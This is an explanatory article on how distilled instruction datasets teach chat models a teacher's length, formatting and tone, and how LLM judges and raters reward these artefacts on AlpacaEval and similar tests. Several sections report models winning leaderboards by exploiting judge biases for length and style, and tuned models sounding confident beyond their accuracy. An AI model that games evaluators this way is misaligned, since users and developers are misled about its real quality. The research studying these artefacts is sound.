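# Length and style artefacts in open instruction-tuning datasets, and how they inflate the apparent quality of chat models

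## Instruction datasets, distillation and how chat models are judged

An instruction-tuning dataset pairs requests with answers, and developers use it to turn a language model into an assistant. In many open datasets, a stronger model wrote the answers. A chat model trained on them picks up that model's habits (how much it writes, how many headings and bullet points it uses, how it opens and closes) along with whatever skill it learns. Human raters and automatic judges tend to give higher scores to answers that show some of these habits, so a chat model can look better than it is. The first experiments on this problem date from 2023 and 2024, soon after small teams found that they could build a passable assistant for a few hundred dollars. Training on another model's answers has since become the normal way to build an open chat model.

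### From base model to chat model

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may well answer, but it may also add more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model further on example conversations.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, converted twelve open datasets to a single format for this purpose. One marker opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's turn, and an end marker closes each answer. The model reads the whole conversation as one string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training loss is

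$$L = -\sum_j m_j \, \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that token. The factor $m_j$ is 1 if the token belongs to an answer and 0 if it belongs to a request. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce $L$, which makes the dataset's answers more probable. The model still uses the requests as context, but its predictions of them don't count towards the loss. The recipe has changed little since. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil language model, also describes computing the loss only on the assistant's replies.

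The loss formula does not distinguish tokens that carry facts from tokens that carry style. Suppose the training answer to a question about Australia's capital is "Great question! The capital of Australia is Canberra." Training corrects the model for failing to predict "Great" in the same way as for failing to predict "Canberra", although only a token or two of the answer carries the fact. Bullets and heading signs are also tokens, so the model learns layout the same way. It also learns length, because the end marker is part of the answer and counts towards the loss. If the dataset's answers usually run to several paragraphs, the model learns that an end marker after the first sentence is improbable, and it keeps writing.

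So the loss trains the model to reproduce an answer's length, layout and tone as much as its facts. The model may not learn all of these equally well, and some researchers have claimed that it learns the style but little of the knowledge.

### Where the answers come from

Distillation, which some papers call imitation, means training one model (the student) on answers written by another (the teacher). In 2023 there were still serious alternatives to distillation for building a dataset.

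People can write the examples in an instruction dataset from scratch. Wang and colleagues' collection included two such datasets, Dolly with about 15,000 examples and Open Assistant 1 with about 35,000. LIMA, also from 2023, has only 1,000. Its makers picked most of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote the rest themselves. It is cheaper to convert test and training material for older language tasks, such as classification or question answering, by putting an instruction in front of each item. Flan V2 is the best-known dataset made this way. Its answers are mostly very short, because the correct response to a classification task may be a single word.

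Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for generated data with *Alpaca*. They started from 175 tasks written by people and used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to produce 52,000 examples. They then fine-tuned the smallest version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, on these examples. They put the cost of reproducing this work below $600, and in a preliminary evaluation they found that the student model behaved qualitatively similarly to text-davinci-003. Later work on artefacts set out to check claims that an inexpensively trained student roughly matches its teacher.

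The last source is existing conversations between users and chat models. ShareGPT was a site where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT and other models. Vicuna's developers trained it, one of the most popular open chat models of 2023, on such exchanges but never released their exact dataset, so Wang and colleagues had to use a reproduction. The answers in that reproduction were on average more than five times as long as Alpaca's. WildChat is a later and tidier collection of a million conversations. According to Ai2's *Open data* page, the institute gathered them by offering free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 to users who consented to share their conversations.

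In datasets of shared conversations, people wrote the requests and a model wrote the answers. The loss applies only to the answers, so the training targets are model-written. These datasets are easy to mistake for human data in 2026, when many advertise real user prompts.

Model-written answers now dominate. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) traced the sources of 83 widely used datasets, producing a family tree of 430 datasets with 971 links between them. It describes data made entirely from scratch as rare. Among general-purpose datasets, the number of new ones with no traceable ancestor fell from 41 in 2024 to 5 in 2025. *OpenDataArena* (2025), which compares about 120 open datasets, shows the same pattern of reuse and distillation. It also shows how far attention has moved from conversation, with mathematics making up 34.3 percent of the collection, code 30.6 percent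 and general material 20.8 percent. Both surveys come from the same laboratory in Shanghai. Both select for popularity, so they are better evidence about what people use than about everything that exists.

The recipes of individual models are more concrete:

- *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on Ai2's fully open model family, lists the sources of 2.15 million requests for the supervised fine-tuning of its chat version. Open Assistant, Flan and the multilingual collection Aya together supply about 9 percent of them. Where older answers came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the team replaced them with answers from GPT-4.1.
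- For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used 4.9 million chat examples with answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. It added 4.6 million more whose answers came from that model and two Qwen3 models.
- For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA started its chat data from real users' requests, sampled several answers to each from the Chinese model GLM-5, and had a scoring model pick the best.

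Two details in these recipes bear on length and style. The Nemotron 3 Ultra recipe uses an automatic judge in producing the data, so whatever that judge favours is over-represented before training starts. For programming problems without test cases, Nemotron-Cascade 2's developers deliberately selected for length. They generally kept the longer reasoning traces on the assumption, which may be correct, that length reflects more thorough analysis.

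A developer who reuses an open dataset can inherit the habits of a teacher model that someone else chose. For example, the mix in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) takes about 2.3 million of its 2.9 million examples from an Olmo 3 dataset and much of the rest from Nemotron-Cascade 2, including science answers that GPT-OSS-120B wrote.

Some teams use little synthetic data, mostly when they want a language or culture that the large teacher models handle badly. *PLLuM* (2025), a project for Polish, used 77,574 examples. People wrote or adapted nearly half of them, 43.6 percent were converted from language tasks, and only 7.3 percent were synthetic.

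### Three ways of scoring a chat model

A checkable test is a benchmark whose answers are right or wrong regardless of the marker's taste. Its questions may be multiple choice, have a number as the answer, or ask for a program that the tester can run. Marking takes little work, and adding headings to an answer has little effect on its score. But most requests to chat models, such as those for advice, a draft email or an explanation, have no single correct answer.

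For open-ended requests, evaluators therefore fall back on preference. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) defines human pairwise evaluation as a method in which a person picks the better of two answers and sometimes indicates by how much. The largest public version is the Arena, first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. A visitor sends a request to two anonymous models and votes for one of the replies. The site converts the votes into chess-style ratings, where the gap between two ratings corresponds to an expected share of wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, treat the Arena as a silver standard but point out that live voting costs too much for routine use during model development.

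An LLM judge, a language model that takes the voter's place, fills that gap. AlpacaEval, from the Stanford group behind Alpaca, is the benchmark of this kind that appears most often in research on length.

1. The test has a fixed list of 805 instructions. Wang and colleagues give the breakdown: 252 from the Self-Instruct evaluation set, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from a set by Anthropic and 80 from Vicuna.
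2. The model under test answers every instruction. A reference model, the same for all candidates, has answered them too.
3. The judge reads each pair of answers, in random order so that neither model gains from coming first, and outputs a preference. In the second version of the benchmark this is a probability between 0 and 1 that the candidate's answer is better.
4. The average of these preferences over all 805 instructions, times 100, is the win rate.

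A model compared with itself has a win rate of 50 percent by construction. If the judge gave a candidate 0.8 on half of the instructions and 0.3 on the other half, the candidate's win rate would be 55 percent.

A win rate can therefore be interpreted only if the reference model is known. The first version of *AlpacaEval* used Davinci-003 as the reference and GPT-4 as the judge, and GPT-4 scored 95.3 percent on its leaderboard. The documentation for the second version names GPT-4 Turbo as both reference and judge, and Dubois and colleagues report a score of 23.6 percent for GPT-4 under that version. GPT-4 itself was no worse, but it was compared with a much stronger model by a different judge. Anyone who read the two leaderboards as one would wrongly conclude that Vicuna-13B, at 70.4 percent in the first version, was far better than Claude 3 Opus, at 29.0 percent in the second.

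### Artefacts, and the two links behind an inflated score

An artefact, in the sense that matters here, is a feature of answers that raises a score without making the answer more correct or more useful. Take an invented case in which someone asks how to stop rice from sticking to the pot. One model replies:

> Rinse the rice until the water runs clear, and don't stir it while it cooks.

Another replies:

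> **How to Stop Rice from Sticking**
>
> Great question! Sticky rice is a common problem, but it is easy to avoid.
>
> - **Rinse first:** Rinse the rice until the water runs clear.
> - **Leave it alone:** Don't stir the rice while it cooks.
>
> With these two simple steps, you'll get perfect rice every time!

Both answers contain the same two pieces of advice. If a judge prefers the second, the preference comes from its heading, bullets and extra sentences, which are artefacts of length and style.

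The same features can be useful elsewhere. Headings help in a ten-step installation guide, and a longer answer often contains more information. In *OpenDataArena*'s comparisons, models trained on datasets with longer answers tended to perform better, most clearly in mathematics and science, where the extra length is largely worked reasoning. For code, concise answers worked better. The tests had definite answers, so a judge's bias towards long text is unlikely to explain the results. The artefact is only the part of the score that comes from length without any gain in substance, which makes it hard to measure.

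A dataset inflates a chat model's score in this way only if two conditions hold. A student model trained on long, heavily formatted answers must learn to write that way itself, and the judge, human or machine, must favour such answers even when their content is no better. The advantage also depends on the opponent, because a win rate is relative. A reference model whose answers were equally long and heavily formatted would cancel most of the advantage.

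The developers of AlpacaEval knew about the second link early. According to Dubois and colleagues, they randomised the order of the answers from the start but did not correct for length and style, because human raters in their data had similar preferences. That was defensible for a tool meant to predict human preference, but it meant that agreement with human raters could not expose the problem, since the judge and the raters might share the same bias. Once the benchmark had become a public leaderboard, models could score well by exploiting the judge's biases in ways that human raters would probably not have rewarded. Tatsu Lab, which maintains the benchmark, now warns in its documentation that automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy. AlpacaEval later added length-controlled win rates, which estimate the score if both answers had been equally long, and the Arena added style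 control, which adjusts for length and formatting.

*Olmo 3* describes both links in one training pipeline, though at a later stage than supervised fine-tuning. In preference optimisation, a model trains on pairs of answers, one of them marked as better. The Olmo team built some pairs from a large model's answer and a small model's, and the large model wrote more. For other pairs, a GPT judge chose the winner and tended to choose the longer answer. Models trained on such pairs often became markedly wordier, so the team capped the difference in length at 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs. When the preferred answers are longer, preference optimisation directly favours length. Supervised fine-tuning only gives the model answers to copy, so the first link needs separate evidence at that stage.

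## What a model copies from the model that wrote its training answers

The claim that a student model picks up its teacher's style but little of its knowledge goes back mainly to *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, May 2023). At that time, many people in the industry believed that small teams could catch up with ChatGPT by fine-tuning an open model on its answers. Vicuna's developers, for instance, had put their model at 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this belief by training a series of such students and measuring style and knowledge separately.

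### The 2023 imitation experiment

The researchers started from three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. For training data, they pooled ChatGPT answers that people had already shared, drawn from about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, a research corpus with some 27,000 ChatGPT answers, and 10,000 exchanges with public chatbots on Discord. They varied the amount of this data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens to separate the effect of more imitation data from the effect of a better base model, using model size as a stand-in for quality.

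They then put 255 new requests to each student and to ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared each student's answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or called a tie. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided. The requests excluded programming and languages other than English, because crowd workers could not check such answers reliably. GPT-4 also judged the answers.

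The workers rated about 70 percent of the 13-billion-parameter student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. This figure isn't comparable with an AlpacaEval win rate because it counts ties as successes, so a student that tied every time would score 100 percent. GPT-4's ratings favoured ChatGPT slightly more but followed the same trends. Ratings rose with the size of the base model but hardly changed with more imitation data.

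The results were much less flattering on tests with checkable answers. Gudibande and colleagues used MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (short programming problems) and Natural Questions (questions with brief factual answers). Training on the broad mix of ChatGPT answers did not raise the base model's score on any of them, and lowered it on some. A larger base model did better on all three.

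### Style against knowledge

To find out why the workers had been so impressed, the researchers compared each student's answers with ChatGPT's to the same requests. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so they also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first. The similarity between those two answers is a rough ceiling on how closely a student could match ChatGPT.

| Resemblance to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
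|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in individual words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The student model closed about 97 percent of the gap to the ceiling on list use and 94 percent on length. It picked up the tone within the first 20 million tokens, while its use of lists kept growing with more data.

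The length figure measures whether the student writes more on the requests where ChatGPT writes more. A student whose answers were always exactly twice as long as ChatGPT's would have a perfect correlation of 1. The student had therefore learned which requests get a long answer, but the figure doesn't show that its answers were as long as ChatGPT's. An untrained LLaMA also often fails to answer at all, so part of every increase comes from learning to act as an assistant of any kind. Without a student trained on human-written answers for comparison, the table doesn't separate ChatGPT's own habits from those of assistants in general.

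The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 20 percent of Natural Questions correctly before training on a broad mix of ChatGPT's answers and 15 percent afterwards. The smaller LLaMA fell from 17 percent to 10. ChatGPT scored 31 percent. The researchers also tried training on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had generated to resemble the test, which raised the larger model to 27 percent and the smaller one to 22. They concluded that a model can imitate a narrow skill fairly well, but that a model trained to imitate ChatGPT in general mostly picks up its style.

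One of the paper's examples shows how a rater could be fooled. The request is to explain how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both train a program by trial and error. REINFORCE adjusts the program's behaviour, called its policy, according to the total reward it collected, which is a noisy signal. Actor-critic methods reduce this noise by adding a second learned component, the critic, which estimates how good a situation is. ChatGPT's answer contains this explanation and has an introductory paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary that begins with "Overall".

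The student's answer has the same structure, but its first bullet wrongly describes REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action. Standard REINFORCE has no critic. Another bullet contrasts learning the policy with learning the actor, which are two names for the same thing. Gudibande and colleagues call the answer completely inaccurate. That is slightly harsh, since all four bullets are wrong but the opening sentence correctly describes a combination of a policy and a value estimate. A crowd worker who doesn't know the field can judge the answer by little besides its structure and confident tone. A single chosen example can't show how often this happened.

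### Could the format of the test explain the drop?

Natural Questions uses exact-match scoring, which counts an answer only if it is the same as a reference answer. One of the example questions on which the researchers based their targeted data asks who sang "Who Wants to Be a Millionaire" in *High Society*, and the reference answer is "Frank Sinatra". A student model that replies with a full sentence about Sinatra's performance gets the fact right but scores zero. Models trained on ChatGPT conversations learn to reply in full sentences, while models trained on the targeted dataset learn to give short answers, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to answer in just a few words.

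The gap between 15 and 27 therefore reflects both knowledge and format. Whether the student models saw examples of the expected format in the prompt matters a good deal, but the paper is inconsistent about this. The main text reports three examples, while the caption of the results table reports none. Counting an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere would have been a simple check, but the paper reports no such check. Gudibande and colleagues partly concede the point by attributing the declines to a tension between conversational training data and the tests.

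The gain from targeted data has a similar problem. Six thousand pairs can contain only a small fraction of the facts that Natural Questions tests, so most of the seven-point rise probably came from teaching LLaMA to put facts it already had into the right form. This would fit the researchers' view that fine-tuning mainly helps a model extract knowledge from its earlier training. It also makes the result weak evidence that ChatGPT passed on any facts.

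Format is unlikely to explain everything, though. A chatty style should lower scores less on multiple-choice questions, but MMLU scores didn't improve either. A format penalty would have to hide real gains on exam, programming and factual questions all at once.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice tests. It took the option to which each model gave the highest probability as that model's answer, so the models wrote nothing and couldn't lose points for writing too much. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B went from 71.8 to 71.7 percent and Mistral-7B from 59.6 to 59.7, while Llama-3.1-8B rose from 64.1 to 68.4. Over all nine combinations of model and test, accuracy rose significantly in four and fell significantly in one. The tuned models were companies' own chat models, not imitations of ChatGPT,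 so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that general instruction tuning often adds little to what such tests measure, even when verbosity can't lower the score. The claim that broad imitation didn't make LLaMA much more knowledgeable holds up better than the claim that it made LLaMA less knowledgeable, which is shaky.

### Caveats and a reply from 2023

Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in their study. ChatGPT's training data might have included some of the test questions, which would inflate its scores and widen the apparent gap. They trained students only to reproduce ChatGPT's answers, although a developer could also use the teacher to give feedback on a student's own attempts. They also used simple methods to collect data. They found that copying ChatGPT's style made the students' text less toxic, because the students learned to decline certain requests as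 ChatGPT does.

The conference version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) adds a test of school mathematics, on which more imitation data brought little improvement. Its summary is milder than the earlier version's because it credits imitation with teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but it still concludes that more imitation data alone cannot close the gap with proprietary models.

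In a comparison of twelve datasets, also from 2023, Wang and colleagues replied that imitation data does bring real gains if it is varied enough. The two findings are closer than they sound, because the imitation experiment itself found improvement on tasks that the training data covered heavily, and a more varied collection covers more tasks. The broad mix of 2023 was mostly everyday conversations. Much of the open data of 2025 and 2026 is mathematics and code with worked reasoning, so the 2023 scores are little evidence of what a student can learn from it.

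### Habits that come with instruction tuning

The base LLaMA model was a poor baseline for style because it barely behaved like an assistant. Two studies from 2026 compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions more closely, and both find that tuning changes how much a model writes.

Proskurina and colleagues asked three pairs of models to explain their answers to multiple-choice questions. In every pair, the instruction-tuned model wrote longer explanations than its base model, and its five explanations of the same answer resembled one another more. The measured difference in length is probably an underestimate, since the researchers cut off all explanations at 100 tokens.

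Expressed confidence also rose, an effect similar to the authoritative tone of the 2023 students. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science, the average probability Llama-3.1-8B gave to its answer being right rose from 49.2 percent before tuning to 90.4 percent after, while its accuracy stayed at 82.2 percent. The base model had been underconfident, so tuning brought its estimates closer to its true accuracy. On MMLU, the same model's confidence rose from 48.2 to 91.8 percent, but its accuracy reached only 68.4 percent and its estimates became less reliable. Tuning thus seems to produce a confident tone whether or not the model's accuracy justifies it.

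*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 40 requests for explanations, advice and analysis, each with a trivial restriction added, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". The instruction-tuned models usually gave much shorter and thinner answers, though they could have given the same explanation in slightly different words. Under the comma ban, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 51 percent of its usual number of words, Mistral-7B 46 percent and Qwen2.5-7B only 9 percent. When the models first answered freely and then rewrote the answer without commas, the figures were 100, 86 and 40 percent. So Llama and Mistral could write at length without commas, but didn't when the ban applied from the start.

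The base versions showed no such pattern. An LLM judge rated how thoroughly each pair of answers covered the topic, and the restrictions changed the average rating as follows:

| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8% | −25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7% | −48.1% |
| Mistral-7B | −11% | −17.4% |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tried to predict the length of an answer before the model generated any of it. They fitted a linear formula to the model's internal state at the end of the request. For five instruction-tuned models, the formula accounted for 51 to 94 percent of the variation in length. For the two base models with reported figures, it did worse than guessing the average length in every case. In their view, instruction tuning teaches a narrow set of answer templates that include length.

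A base model may ignore an instruction to avoid commas, in which case a small effect would not show that the model is robust. The difference between Mistral's base and tuned versions is also modest. Companies' instruction-tuned models have usually been through preference optimisation too, so neither study can show that supervised fine-tuning alone causes the habits.

However, the restricted answers contained just under half of the individual factual claims in the unrestricted ones, which complicates the idea that style is only superficial. When bullet points and numbered lists were banned, answers kept 89 percent of their usual length but only 58 percent of the claims. If this is right, a tuned model relies on its usual layout to present the facts it has learned, and an evaluator who forbids that layout may lose some of the content too.

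### Recognising the teacher

None of this shows that a student takes on the habits of its particular teacher, as opposed to those of assistants in general. Research on detecting distillation comes closer. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, counted characteristic phrases in 200 answers to mathematics problems from each of three models that often serve as teachers:

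- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct used numbered headings of the form "Step 1" in all 200 answers, on average about seven times per answer.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 66 answers.
- QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "I've got this problem" in 35.

Teacher models also differ in how much they write. On one set of reasoning problems, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote 525 words on average, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote 284 in its final answers and more than 5,000 when its reasoning was included. A developer's choice of teacher therefore affects the length of the training answers, even if the developer didn't intend it to.

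These counts describe teachers, and Rawat and colleagues did not repeat them for students. Their main method does examine students. It takes an answer $y_k$ by each candidate teacher $k$ and compares two models' average loss per token on it, that of the student $S$ and that of a reference model $R$, an earlier version of the same model:

$$f_k = \ell_R(y_k) - \ell_S(y_k)$$

A large $f_k$ means training has made this teacher's way of answering more probable. The candidate with the highest scores is the likely teacher. The comparison with the earlier version is necessary because some teachers' text is easy for any model to predict.

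The researchers trained small student models, each on about 1,000 answers from one of three teacher models, and kept the 19 whose mathematics scores improved. The method identified the right teacher for all 19. In a separate run, it succeeded after 32 training examples. The researchers had cut all answers to at most 2,048 tokens so that length alone could not reveal the teacher.

The teacher seems to be identifiable more by style than by content. The score alone can't show this, because it mixes wording with substance, but two other results suggest it. Students trained on mathematics remained identifiable when the researchers tested them with programming tasks, where the facts and methods are quite different. And when a special prompt had changed the teacher's usual way of writing in the training data, the method found the right teacher for only half of the students.

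More direct evidence comes from OpenAI's o1, which uses unusually many characters outside the basic English set, such as typographic bullets. Rawat and colleagues trained four student models on o1's answers, then replaced these characters with plain codes and measured how much that raised each student's loss relative to its untrained version. The effect was larger in all four students than in any of the comparison models, though the test used only 100 questions. If students pick up their teacher's bullet characters, they presumably pick up its headings too.

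### Reasoning length without the skill

Many recent student models learn from a teacher's reasoning as well as its final answers, so they can also copy how long the teacher thinks before answering. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, trained the same student, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the same questions about long documents, with answers from three different teachers. They tested students and teachers on CL-bench, where a model must apply rules and facts from a document it has just read. An LLM judge passes an answer only if it meets every requirement on a list.

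| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's reasoning, median tokens | Student's reasoning, median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 7,850 | 7,626 |

Before this training, the student scored 13.7 and reasoned for 3,026 tokens, so all three versions learned something useful. Each version's reasoning length was within about 10 percent of its teacher's, but the students' scores did not rank in the same order as the teachers'. Kimi-K3 scored highest of the teachers, yet its student scored lowest, by only a tenth of a point.

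Wu and colleagues suggest that the student copied Kimi-K3's brevity without the ability to answer correctly while being brief. In one test case, the model plays a grumpy neighbour who helps to install a doorbell and must gruffly refuse personal questions. The user has lost a screw and asks whether the neighbour has one at home, which is partly practical and partly personal. Kimi-K3 answered correctly. Its student reasoned for 155 tokens, overlooked the personal part and failed. The student of Qwen3.8-2.4T used 408 tokens to go through the rules one by one and answered correctly.

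In this setting, some of the extra length improves performance, so not all of it is an artefact. When the researchers trained their best student further by reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for meeting requirements, it scored 24.6 with a median of 10,481 reasoning tokens. With a penalty on long reasoning, it scored 20.9 and used 4,012 tokens.

The ranking of the teachers deserves less weight than the copying of their length. The best student had a teacher from its own model family, so a closer match in style could explain its lead just as well as longer reasoning. The advantage also nearly vanished after reinforcement learning, when the student first trained on GLM-5.2's answers scored 24.5.

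### Keeping the teacher's substance and the student's style

If a mismatch in style can hold a student back, it might help to train on answers that have the teacher's content in the student's own manner. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, built a method for this called TESSY. It starts by splitting the training loss into two sums:

$$L = L_{\text{substance}} + L_{\text{style}}$$

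The first covers tokens that help to solve the task, such as code and numbers. The second covers connecting phrases such as "wait" or "okay, let's see". The aim is to take the first kind of token from the teacher and the second from the student, so that training changes the student's reasoning and leaves its manner mostly alone. The two models write each training answer together:

1. The student writes up to 20 tokens, usually beginning with a stock phrase.
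2. A small classifier finds the first token that belongs to the substance and discards everything from there on.
3. The teacher continues from the cut, again for up to 20 tokens, and a second classifier cuts its text at the first token of style.
4. The models keep alternating until the reasoning is complete. If a classifier finds nothing to cut, the same model carries on. The student then writes the final answer alone.

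Huang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher and Qwen3-8B, which was already a reasoning model, as the student. On OJBench, a set of competition programming problems, the student scored 18.75 before training. Training on answers written entirely by the teacher lowered its score to 8.73, while training on TESSY's answers, written jointly by the teacher and student, raised it to 25.43. On LiveCodeBench-Pro, the corresponding scores were 25.35, 22.10 and 36.69. The teacher wrote more than three quarters of the tokens in the joint answers. When the teacher came from the same model family as the student, TESSY's advantage over teacher-only data shrank to about one point, as expected if style were the problem.

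Other results from the same study suggest that style is only part of the explanation. In one comparison, the student wrote all the reasoning and the final answer in its own words, guided by a solution from the teacher, yet training on these answers lowered its OJBench score to 14.22. The jointly written answers also solved more OJBench problems within a limit of 40,000 tokens than the teacher did alone, apparently because the student's influence made the reasoning end sooner. Some of the gain may therefore come from a higher share of finished, correct solutions. The boundary between style and substance is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that words such as "wait" and "hmm" help a model to reason.

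The damage from teacher-only data also depends on the student model. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B gained slightly from it. Training the base version of Qwen3-8B on either teacher-only or TESSY data raised its scores, with TESSY ahead by 0.43 points on OJBench and 7.09 on LiveCodeBench-Pro. A developer who turns a base model into an assistant can therefore copy a teacher's style along with its answers and still see scores rise, so the developer has little reason to look for the style in the data.

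## Twelve datasets on one base model: answer length and win rate

A developer who fine-tunes on a single dataset can see that scores rose, but not whether style was the reason. A better test is to train the same base model on many datasets and score every version in the same way. Wang and colleagues did this in 2023. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B separately on twelve open datasets, going through each one twice, and scored the results on five checkable tests:

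- MMLU, the multiple-choice exam questions
- 200 grade-school maths problems
- BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks
- TydiQA, questions in eleven languages, each with a passage that contains the answer
- HumanEval, 164 short programming problems

They also ran the first version of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from Davinci-003. The table lists the datasets from the shortest answers to the longest.

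| Training dataset | Mean answer length (tokens) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural Instructions | 23.6 | 8.4 | 46.4 |
| Self-Instruct | 29.3 | 5.0 | 30.4 |
| Flan V2 | 31.2 | 3.2 | 50.6 |
| SuperNI | 38.7 | 4.2 | 49.7 |
| Baize | 52.8 | 21.9 | 43.7 |
| CoT | 53.2 | 6.0 | 44.2 |
| Alpaca | 64.6 | 21.9 | 45.0 |
| Code-Alpaca | 67.8 | 15.8 | 42.5 |
| Dolly | 91.3 | 13.7 | 45.6 |
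| GPT4-Alpaca | 161.8 | 63.1 | 46.9 |
| Open Assistant 1 | 212.5 | 58.1 | 43.3 |
| ShareGPT | 357.8 | 70.5 | 49.3 |

Before fine-tuning, LLaMA 13B scored 42.3 on MMLU. It has no win rate because a base model barely follows instructions. Only the three datasets with the longest answers produced models that beat Davinci-003 more than half the time. The other nine models won at most 22 percent of the time. The model trained on Flan V2 had the highest MMLU score but the lowest win rate.

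The pattern doesn't seem to require a strong teacher. People wrote both Dolly and Open Assistant 1 from scratch, yet the model trained on Open Assistant's longer answers won 58.1 percent of its comparisons, while the Dolly model won 13.7 percent. The Dolly model did slightly better on MMLU. The comparisons somewhat favoured the Open Assistant model, since 188 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions come from that project's own evaluation set. But even if it had won all 188, it would have needed to win about 45 percent of the rest to reach its score.

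### A judge that only counts tokens

Wang and colleagues then counted the unique tokens in each trained 13B model's answers and took the average per answer. A word used five times in an answer counts once, so the number rises with length but not with repetition. Its correlation with the win rate was 0.96.

They also built a dummy judge that ignores the request and always picks the answer with more unique tokens. Its win rates were generally higher than GPT-4's, but the relationship between the two was nearly linear, and a straight line accounted for 91 percent of the variation between models. Counting unique tokens alone could therefore have produced a similar ranking to GPT-4's.

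That figure describes averages over whole models, so GPT-4 may have picked the answer with more unique tokens in far fewer than 91 percent of individual comparisons. A model that writes more varied answers may also write better ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 strongly preferred long, varied text and that this preference could hide differences in ability, but they did not believe it was merely counting tokens.

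### Training length against each score

Wang and colleagues did not report how the length of the *training* answers relates to the scores, but the table above contains what is needed to calculate it. For mean answer lengths $x_i$ and scores $y_i$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over the twelve datasets. For the win rate this gives $24{,}794 / \sqrt{109{,}027 \times 6{,}788} \approx 0.91$. For MMLU it gives $1{,}458 / \sqrt{109{,}027 \times 302} \approx 0.25$.

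The same calculation gives 0.60 for programming, 0.34 for maths, 0.31 for BIG-Bench Hard and −0.58 for TydiQA. MMLU alone would overstate the case, because models trained on longer answers did tend to be better at programming. The negative figure for TydiQA probably comes partly from the answer format, since the scoring measures word overlap with a short reference answer and penalises extra words. Wang and colleagues suspected that the models had also lost some of their multilingual ability, because most of the datasets contain little besides English.

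Twelve datasets are enough to establish that longer training answers went with higher win rates in this collection. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.71 to 0.98, and leaving out ShareGPT still gives a correlation of 0.93. But much of the correlation comes from the gap between the three datasets with long answers and the nine with short ones. Among those nine, the correlation is only 0.60, which could easily be chance with so few points.

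The MMLU figure is far less certain. Its interval runs from −0.37 to 0.72, so a fairly strong link between length and knowledge is still possible. The figure also depends heavily on Self-Instruct, whose answers are short and came from an early, weak GPT-3 model. Without Self-Instruct, the correlation falls to 0.13. With all twelve models included and five worked examples given before each MMLU question, it is about 0.02.

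This correlation can't show that length caused the wins, because the datasets also differ in teacher, subject matter, size and number of turns per conversation. It also may not hold for other base models, since all twelve points come from one. *OpenDataArena* found that datasets ranked by maths scores came in nearly the same order on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, with a rank correlation of 0.90. On general tests the correlation was −0.32, so datasets that did well on one model tended to do worse on the other.

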